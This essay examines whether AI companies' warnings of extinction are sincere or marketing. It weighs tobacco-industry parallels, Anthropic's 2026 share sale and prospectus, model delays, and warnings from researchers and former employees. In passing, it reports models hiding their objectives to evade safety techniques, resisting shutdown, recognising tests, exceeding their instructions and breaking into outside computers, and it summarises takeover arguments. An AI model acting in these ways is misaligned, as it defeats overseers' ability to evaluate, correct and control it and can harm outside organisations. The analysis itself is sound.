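A large company that backs regulation for commercial gain has to be fairly confident that customers will come to it rather than to a free or foreign model. The cost of the regulation also has to fall mainly on its rivals, as opponents of the 2009 tobacco law thought would happen when Philip Morris backed that law. A law that applies only to the most expensive models burdens the largest developers and exempts start-ups, so a company hoping to ruin small rivals has reason to oppose it.

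A rule written to protect the public can favour large companies, at least for a while. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites as the European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in 2018. Within a week, the websites' use of outside technology suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, such as Google, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Much of the change had faded by the end of the year. The study doesn't show that the big suppliers wanted the rule, and people whose data it protected may have been better off anyway.

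### Drawing attention away from present harms

Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco strategy. Tobacco companies asked for more research into a present harm, while AI companies, in his account, talk about a future harm so that governments will ignore present ones. In 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law aimed at documented problems such as discrimination, and he thinks the law threatened AI companies' profits. By talking about extinction, the companies could make those problems seem minor and claim that only they could control what they had built.

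He offers some evidence about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of a statement about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months after that, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

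But ChatGPT also appeared between 2021 and 2023, and even without lobbying, it could have changed officials' minds about what AI might do. Kayser-Bril has nothing like the planning memoranda that historians have for the tobacco companies, and he says the executives probably didn't plan the strategy together but saw that the story was powerful and pushed ahead with it. He also finds it suspicious that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023 and then didn't pause. But the letter they signed asked all AI laboratories to pause together, not individually.

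His best observation may be that technology companies still use the old tobacco strategy when it suits them. In a trial in early 2026 over whether Meta and YouTube had designed addictive services, the companies' experts said the evidence was too weak to blame the products. So some technology companies say "more research is needed" about a harm they are being sued over, while AI companies speak freely about one that nobody can sue over yet. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), an earlier AlgorithmWatch paper, explains why it might be safe for AI companies to do this. If AI stays controllable, their profits are secure, and if it doesn't, profits will no longer matter. But this argument covers only the catastrophe itself. A government that believed the warning could restrict the companies long before any catastrophe, and that would cost them a great deal.

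Swoboda and colleagues, most of whom are philosophers, examine the distraction argument premise by premise. As they reconstruct it, the premises are that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while pushing for self-regulation, lets companies steer those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. A further premise is that these effects distract from real harms. For each effect they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

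They answer that executives dominated policy debates in other industries too, usually by playing risks down. Companies still have to respond to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did in 2024 when it took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Politicians also still address present harms. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They add that frightening people would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation, because it may lead them to demand more.

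One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer. The examples are still real, but they show only that politicians did something about present harms, not what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some distraction is possible, for instance if laws applied only to AI systems with abilities that no system yet has. A company could support very strict rules of that kind and keep selling its current products. They think politicians have not taken this approach so far.

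In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract ordinary people. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all, 1,500 British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, or how much they would matter.

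Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. In every group of the largest experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

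One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the many comparisons. The larger third experiment found a small difference in the other direction that could easily have been chance. So a large distraction effect on individual readers looks unlikely, though a small one is possible. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, made a stronger claim, that the experiments show the distraction claim "simply is not true."

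But the distraction claim is mostly about governments. A survey participant can rate both dangers eight out of ten, while a parliamentary committee with time for one more hearing has to choose between an expert on extinction and an expert on biased hiring software. Legislators also hear from lobbyists for months, whereas the participants read five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

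Researchers could study governments directly by comparing the hearing hours, witnesses and research money devoted to each kind of risk before and after a burst of warnings. *Big bang, low bar* notes that by late 2023 the people who set agendas had discussed extinction in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. But according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

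Talk of extinction may not stir up the public much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not produced sustained pressure for AI regulation, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. This could help the critics' case, because a company that wants to sound responsible without provoking a public campaign might find extinction a safer subject than unemployment. But talk of extinction also looks like a weak way to distract voters, who seem to go on worrying about their jobs.

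### Selling the hazard or the remedy

A company that makes burglar alarms gains when people fear burglars, because it sells a remedy. That interest is enough to explain its advertisements. A cigarette company, however, sells the hazard itself, so fear of smoking drives customers away.

Some companies sell both a harmful product and an alternative to it. Philip Morris International criticises cigarettes and offers smokers a device that heats tobacco, and DuPont made chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and later sold substitutes for them. Such a company has less to lose by condemning the old product once the new one is ready, and it gains most if customers can't easily buy the new one elsewhere. The timing of its warning may therefore depend on when it can produce the alternative, as well as on the evidence.

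An AI company can be in either position, depending on what it warns about. If it warns that criminals will use AI to break into company networks, and it sells AI that finds and repairs the weaknesses, it is selling a remedy. It is also selling a remedy when it says that somebody will build superintelligence and that a careful company should get there first. In that case, it presents itself as the remedy, and its customers are investors, recruits and governments. Bristow and colleagues cite critics who hear this message as "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you."

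If the company says that the model it sells today deceives users in some tests, any trust it gains by being open has to make up for the customers it loses.

To tell these cases apart, a listener can ask what she would do if she believed the warning. If she would buy more from the company, invest in it or give it more authority, the company stands to gain from the warning, as an alarm maker would, and she should want evidence from someone without that interest. If she would cancel her subscription, the warning could lose the company a customer, and she needs a more specific explanation than marketing. A general warning about extinction is hard to classify because it doesn't imply a particular response. One listener may conclude that nobody should build such systems, and another that the safest course is to buy shares in the most careful company.

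## What AI companies gain and lose by warning

Most heads of the largest technology companies dismissed talk of human extinction from AI. If such talk generally helped sell technology, they would have taken it up long ago. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (now Meta) in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said the arrival of AI with general human abilities didn't worry him at all, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. At the end of 2024, Elon Musk was the only current head of a technology giant who had said outright that AI could wipe out humanity.

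Huang's calm about AI did not hurt Nvidia, whose market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out. Zuckerberg seems to have thought that frightening talk about AI was bad for business. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

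But warning could still be good business for some companies. Meta and Amazon already had huge numbers of customers and a lot to lose from new laws. Anthropic was a newcomer, and a reputation for caution set it apart from its rivals. So a critic can accept that most technology executives had good reason to keep quiet and still think that warning was profitable for Anthropic.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has sounded less gloomy about AI over time. He wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in May 2023 he signed the statement on extinction. That November he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only drawback he named was job market upheaval. In 2026 he called Anthropic's warnings "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*.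 A critic could say he warned while OpenAI needed attention and stopped once it had plenty. He may also have changed his mind, or begun to worry about regulation as the company grew.

Defenders of the companies disagree about xAI, Musk's AI company. Some list it with Meta among the companies that don't talk about extinction, while others count Musk among the loudest in warning of it. Musk has issued such warnings for more than a decade. In 2023 he signed the letter asking for a pause and founded xAI, and in 2024 he supported a California bill on catastrophic risks that much of the industry fought. Customers and investors hear Musk's warnings whatever xAI itself publishes, so it is a mistake to call the company silent.

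### What warning costs

A company's warning can lead to expensive regulation if legislators believe it. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Meta's opposition fit Zuckerberg's view that the fears were exaggerated. OpenAI's opposition was harder to reconcile with the statement Altman had signed the year before, although the company argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

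Companies and their investors have since spent money on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. The Fortune article *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025; updated February 2026) reported that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a political committee that favours regulation and opposes committees backed by OpenAI's investors. If the leading AI companies all expected regulation to protect them from competition, OpenAI's investors would presumably want it too. But $20 million was only about 0.005 percent of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February 2026, so even a small commercial advantage would repay it.

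In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a cyberattack carried out largely by AI. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, replied that the company was frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, "out of existence". Anthropic does have a commercial reason to want fewer such models. It has warned that competition from cheaper open-source models could push down its prices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Fortune (2025) quoted Amodei as calling the debate about open source a "red herring".

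In June 2026 Amodei asked for a law that would also bind Anthropic. Outside organisations would test AI models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and the government could block models that failed, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. President Trump had just issued an order that left testing voluntary. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reported that Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for proposals on testing. A company that privately thought its models were harmless might not mind the tests, but it would be giving officials the power to stop its sales. LeCun could still object that testing would burden open-source developers more, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

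The public has become hostile to AI, and the companies have noticed. Axios cites a Pew survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. It also cites a CNBC count of 48 data centre projects, together worth over $150 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. In Missouri, voters removed half of a city council over a $6 billion data centre. Until September 2026, much of the backlash was about lost jobs, faked videos and electricity bills, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, so talk of extinction can't explain all of it.

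If warnings make people hostile, they hurt every AI company. If Amodei frightens a town into rejecting a data centre, it may be Google's, while Anthropic keeps any credit it earns for candour. Warning could therefore be profitable for one company even when it harms the industry as a whole, which would explain why Altman and LeCun resent Anthropic's warnings so much.

The politics of AI changed quickly after Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026. Within about a day and a half, posts about the warning had 142 million views on X and members of Congress from both parties were calling for action. Even Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses beating China, said AI needed guardrails. Axios described the companies as "in full panic" about losing control of the politics. In Britain, the minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence. He acknowledged that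 some considered the warnings "marketing hype" ahead of the companies' share sales, but wrote that governments had to step in "either way", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Anthropic also lost government business. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using them, and the defence department declared the company a "supply-chain risk". According to CBS News' *Full interview*, the designation restricts military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it, but that a divided appeal court upheld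 the designation in September. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The dispute is evidence that the company will give up sales over some of its principles, but it began because Anthropic refused to allow particular uses, not because it talked about extinction.

Warnings may also create legal trouble. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which campaign groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. A company that has spent years describing such harm would struggle to deny that it knew about the risk. Cigarette companies could tell a jury that the smoker had read the warning label and chosen to smoke anyway. That defence would help AI companies less, because the victims of an AI catastrophe might never have used the product.

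OpenAI gave up something more definite on 28 September 2026, when it shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Few customers would pay extra for software that exceeds its instructions, so the announcement was poor advertising. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI believed the model had a serious fault. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because any sensible manufacturer might hold back a faulty product to avoid lawsuits and angry customers.

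### What the companies gained

Anthropic's warnings have not stopped it from growing. According to Moran, its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times as much as in the same months of 2025. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* gave its value as $183 billion in November 2025. By the following May, investors were paying a price that valued it at $965 billion. So the defence that no company would frighten the public because doing so would ruin it is wrong, at least for this company in these years.

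It is harder to say whether the warnings helped. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses in late 2025, and Amodei has said, when talking about safety, that "businesses value trust and reliability". He evidently thinks a reputation for caution brings in customers. But companies also buy Claude because it writes code and answers their customers' questions. OpenAI's estimated value had reached $500 billion by February 2026, under a chief executive who had largely stopped talking about extinction. This suggests that investors were putting money into AI companies whether or not they warned.

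Concern about AI's dangers helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to found the company because they wanted to develop AI more safely. A researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone would probably prefer an employer who takes that risk seriously. But staff recruited this way expect the company to act on its warnings, and some have resigned because they thought it didn't.

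Attention is the most obvious gain from warning, but its value is the hardest to judge. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and his posts reached an audience that most advertisers could never afford. Some of those readers may have concluded that Claude is very capable, but others were legislators, who can regulate AI companies.

### Warnings before a share sale

People who defend the companies sometimes point to timing. If warnings were meant to attract money, they argue, companies would warn most when they were raising it. In October 2024, when Anthropic was looking for investors, Amodei published a long and mostly hopeful essay about curing diseases and ending poverty. In 2026, however, the warnings and the money arrived together:

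| 2026 | Warnings from Anthropic | Money |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | Amodei publishes a long essay on the dangers of AI | Anthropic announces a valuation of $380 billion |
| May and June | The company warns that AI may soon build its own successors; Amodei asks for power to block models | Investors put in $65 billion |
| September | Amodei calls for the industry to slow down | The company prepares to sell shares |
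| October | The prospectus mentions existential risk | The company publishes its prospectus |
| November | Amodei promises to slow training if necessary, then delays a model | The company sells shares to the public |

In his January essay, Amodei described powerful AI as possibly the gravest threat to national security in a century (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The $65 billion investment came on 28 May, according to Anthropic (2026). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei again warned that people might lose control of AI and promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

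The defenders' claim that warnings fade when companies raise money is therefore false for Anthropic in 2026. But the table is also weak evidence for the critics, because Anthropic raised money so often. It announced a new valuation in February, took in more investment in May and sold shares in November. The two-month periods before these events add up to half the year, so about half of all warnings would fall in one of them even if they were issued on random dates.

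The September warnings had other possible causes. AI agents from several companies had broken into outside organisations' computers that summer, and Coxon chose the date of his own resignation. American securities law also limits how far a company can stir up interest in its shares before registering them, so a company about to sell shares may prefer to sound pessimistic. A critic would need evidence like the tobacco companies' planning papers to show that Anthropic timed its warnings for investors.

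### The prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. According to an Associated Press report in Mint, 93 of its 335 pages were about risk. The company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused it or let it act with too much autonomy. It also wrote that some people inside the company shared this concern.

A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of what a company believes. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue if the prospectus left out an important fact it should have contained, and they don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. There is no similar penalty for listing a danger that never materializes. Suppose leaving out a paragraph about rogue AI would create a 1 percent chance of losing a $5 billion lawsuit. The omission would cost the company $50 million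 on average, while a lawyer could write the paragraph in a few hours. The company should include it even if its managers consider the danger remote.

Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic also had less choice than most companies about what to disclose. Amodei, its chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan. If the prospectus had left the subject out, a disappointed investor could have asked why, given that he discussed it publicly. The mention of existential risk therefore reveals little about what the company thinks beyond what Amodei had already said.

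SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business, devoted 38 pages of its prospectus of more than 250 pages to risk, or at most about 15 percent. Anthropic's larger share may reflect a greater fear of AI or only more cautious lawyers.

Some of Anthropic's narrower statements deserve more weight because they are about its own product. The company wrote that its models had become better at getting around certain safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". It also described models resisting shutdown and said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A customer could reasonably hesitate to give such a model access to their accounts.

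Other parts of the document read more like advertising. When Anthropic says its models may improve too quickly for it to test them properly, an investor also learns that they are improving quickly. According to the Associated Press, the founders' letter presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

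The warnings did not put investors off. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, and the company later set the price at $83. Investors ordered about six times the number of shares available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The company and its existing shareholders raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering.

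The price then moved a great deal:

| Date | What happened | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Anthropic sets the offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November | Trading opens | $111.50 |
| 19 November | Trading closes | $97.17 |
| 25 November | Lowest point | $73.85 |
| 3 December | Record high | $122.18 |

The Straits Times attributed the fall to a general sell-off in technology shares and to worries about high valuations, interest rates and the cost of data centres. It did not mention human extinction. The later figures come from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

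Investors may ignore the risk of extinction even if they believe in it, because it threatens every company's shares equally. Suppose a woman can buy a share in Anthropic or one in a railway. She expects each to be worth $100 next year if humanity survives, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it won't. Each share is then worth $90 to her on average, so the danger gives her no reason to prefer the railway. But if she instead sees a 10 percent chance of an accident that ruins only Anthropic, its share is worth $90 and the railway's is still worth $100. A company's warning about the end of the world therefore gives investors less reason to sell its shares than a warning about a fault in its product.

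### Why the companies don't stop

In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls these warnings "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less careful carmakers exist. He considers the AI companies' conduct indefensible whether or not they believe their warnings. If they truly believe they may cause disaster, he argues, they must stop at once and put all their resources into stopping everyone else. If they don't, he thinks they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

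This is a strong moral argument, but it is weaker evidence of what the companies believe, because people often keep doing profitable things they know to be harmful. Philip Morris kept selling cigarettes after its own research manager had found carcinogens in the smoke. One of Newport's readers made a similar point about oil companies, which knew about the dangers of fossil fuels in the 1970s and carried on. An AI company may likewise believe its own warnings and carry on because it wants the money.

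AI companies usually answer that stopping alone would let others take the lead. Ford could not defend selling dangerous trucks this way, because its customers would be safe from those trucks if it stopped making them. A catastrophe caused by superintelligence would reach everyone, whoever built it. But the answer works only if staying in the race lowers the total risk. Suppose a careful company would cause a catastrophe 10 percent of the time if it built superintelligence first, and a careless rival 20 percent of the time. The risk is 20 percent if the careful company drops out, and 15 percent if it stays and has an even chance of winning. However, its presence may also make everyone hurry, and if that adds more than 5 percentage points to the danger whoever wins, the careful company would do better to leave.

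Anthropic can't know these numbers, and it has a large financial interest in guessing that it should stay. Every other company can also tell itself that it is the careful one. Anthropic's founders can't easily say that shareholders force them to continue, because they arranged to hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and trustees with no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of its directors.

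The argument about rivals is more believable from Anthropic than from OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047. Anthropic has at least asked for rules that would bind its rivals too, and has paid people to campaign for them.

Anthropic's own promises are a harder test. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that from 2023 the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if its models approached a new level of danger before it had adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that dropped this commitment. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise*, Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic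 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down on its own without help from regulators.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thought Anthropic was abandoning a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). The timing partly supports her, because Anthropic had rivals when it made the promise and withdrew it when keeping it might have become expensive. But a company that thought its models were harmless could have kept the promise at no cost and continued to benefit from the publicity. Dropping it suggests that Anthropic's managers thought they might have to pause.

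Nine months later Anthropic did slow down slightly on its own. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company would begin training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and that Amodei said no accident had prompted the decision. In his essay, Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He also wrote that stopping AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

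A costly delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but this one may not have cost shareholders money. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion, so a 1 percent rise would have added $13 billion, more than its recent quarterly revenue. The announcement may not have caused the rise, since the shares had begun to recover several days earlier, and Amodei could not have been sure that investors would approve. The delay probably also cost Anthropic less than it would have in the summer, because OpenAI had shelved its own next model two months before the delay.

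Anthropic's conduct between the two announcements was mixed. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the company kept releasing improved versions of its best models. City AM cites a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did not get to examine one of them, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for compulsory outside testing, although the government said the institute continued to work closely with the company.

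In a CBS *60 Minutes* interview broadcast in November 2025, Amodei told Anderson Cooper that AI companies had to talk about what could go wrong, or they could end up like the makers of cigarettes or opioids, who knew about the dangers but didn't talk about them or prevent them. Talking about dangers is easier than preventing them. Philip Morris International now warns people about cigarettes and still sells them. When Cooper raised the accusation that Anthropic's caution was theatre, Amodei replied that people could already verify some of what the company said, and that the rest would depend on the future.

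## Warnings from people who do not sell the product

If Anthropic warns about AI in order to sell shares, that motive explains only Anthropic's warnings. Alan Turing gave a similar warning in 1951, when only a handful of computers existed and he had nothing to sell. Others who warn about AI teach at universities, or left AI companies expecting to lose money by leaving. The less people stand to gain from a sale, the less a sales motive can explain their warnings, though they may have other reasons to exaggerate, or may be wrong.

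### Before there was an industry

Turing said in a lecture that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human abilities, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a society destroys its machines for fear of being overtaken. In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might act too fast for its makers to interfere, so they should be sure they had given it the goal they really wanted. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. He called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Yet he opened the same paper by saying that human survival depended on building such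 a machine soon.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these worries into a long argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one step of it, that human bodies contain useful atoms and that people need many other resources to live. A powerful machine could therefore wipe people out while pursuing a goal that had nothing to do with them. Sam Altman made much the same argument on his blog a year later.

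David Krueger, who researches AI safety at the University of Montreal, told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that it is "demonstrably false" to call concern about extinction a "corporate PR stunt", according to openparliament.ca. He said the concern is decades old and that he had worked in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He is right that the companies did not invent the fear, but a company can still use an old fear in its advertising, as sellers of burglar alarms do. Krueger also conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products.

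The early writers had no commercial motive, but they also had no modern AI system to observe, so readers have to judge their warning as an argument.

### Bengio and Hinton

Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, and Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist, did much of the research behind today's AI. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun, and Hinton later won a Nobel prize. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists all three men's estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Bengio's is 20 percent, Hinton's is 10 to 20 percent, and LeCun's is below 0.01 percent, so the award they share is no reason to believe one of them over another.

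Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger of AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton told the New York Times he no longer thought general AI was decades away. He could have promoted Google's products more easily by staying, and at 75 he had little need for a new career. These facts make a sales motive unlikely, but they don't show that his estimate is accurate.

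### Employees who expected to lose money

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 and quit in April 2024, after losing trust in the company's leaders. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, and estimated in a LessWrong discussion started by simeon_c that the shares he was giving up had made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say.

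Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end. After Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any earned shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2024, *openai fallout*). He could not have known this when he refused to sign, so his decision is still good evidence of sincerity. But he was willing to give up the shares for the freedom to criticise OpenAI, so his refusal shows that he distrusted the company and is weaker evidence of how likely he thought extinction was.

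Mowshowitz writes that everyone who left OpenAI before Kokotajlo had signed the agreement, which forbade them to reveal that it existed. The small number of complaints from former staff before 2024 is therefore weak evidence that they had few concerns. The agreements also weaken the argument that warnings are marketing, because a company that profited from alarming talk by its staff would have less reason to silence them. A critic could reply that OpenAI might welcome claims that its technology is powerful but suppress claims that its managers are careless. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

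Jacob Coxon also gave up shares when he left Anthropic after four months, he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he would have reached that point in about November 2026, the month the company went public. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could gain if his warning made investors keener on AI companies in general. But his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, also said that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what AI models can do, which would probably hurt OpenAI's shares. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, has a larger stake in its success. But he said publicly that the company has no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling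 with our lives*), which was an odd thing to tell investors two months before a share sale.

Critics such as Jones (2026), in the article *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, complain that Coxon barely explained how AI would wipe out humanity and gave nothing to support the claim. This criticism of his resignation post is mostly fair. In the post, Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press and admit their fears in private. If so, the public warnings understate what the companies believe, which is the reverse of hype, but readers cannot check private conversations.

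He was more specific in interviews. He told Mills that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them and think about it, and he pointed to the summer's cyberattacks by AI agents. Outsiders can investigate both claims. They suggest that people struggle to monitor and control current models, but they don't come close to showing that a future model will kill everyone.

Jones goes too far in writing that there is no evidence of AI improving itself, since Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. But Anthropic sells Claude, so a reader who wants independent evidence can't rely on that figure.

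Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later, under pressure from competitors. According to reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal interview, he thought the company's safety work was sincere. His warning was therefore a forecast by someone who had helped train the models, rather than the usual whistleblower's account of hidden wrongdoing.

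### Surveys of researchers

Journalists noticed Coxon and Kokotajlo because the two were alarmed. A survey can also reach researchers who aren't alarmed. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. In October 2023, 2,778 of them took part, or 15 percent of those the emails reached. The invitation described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting mainly people who were worried about AI, and it offered a $50 reward.

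Different groups of respondents, chosen at random, gave the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from one of three causes:

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

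The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

These answers don't fit together well. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is one form of it, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so nobody gave contradictory answers, but the wording clearly affected the estimates, including those for dates. Researchers who gave a probability for each of several years put an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task 34 years away, while those who gave a year for each of several probabilities put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting.

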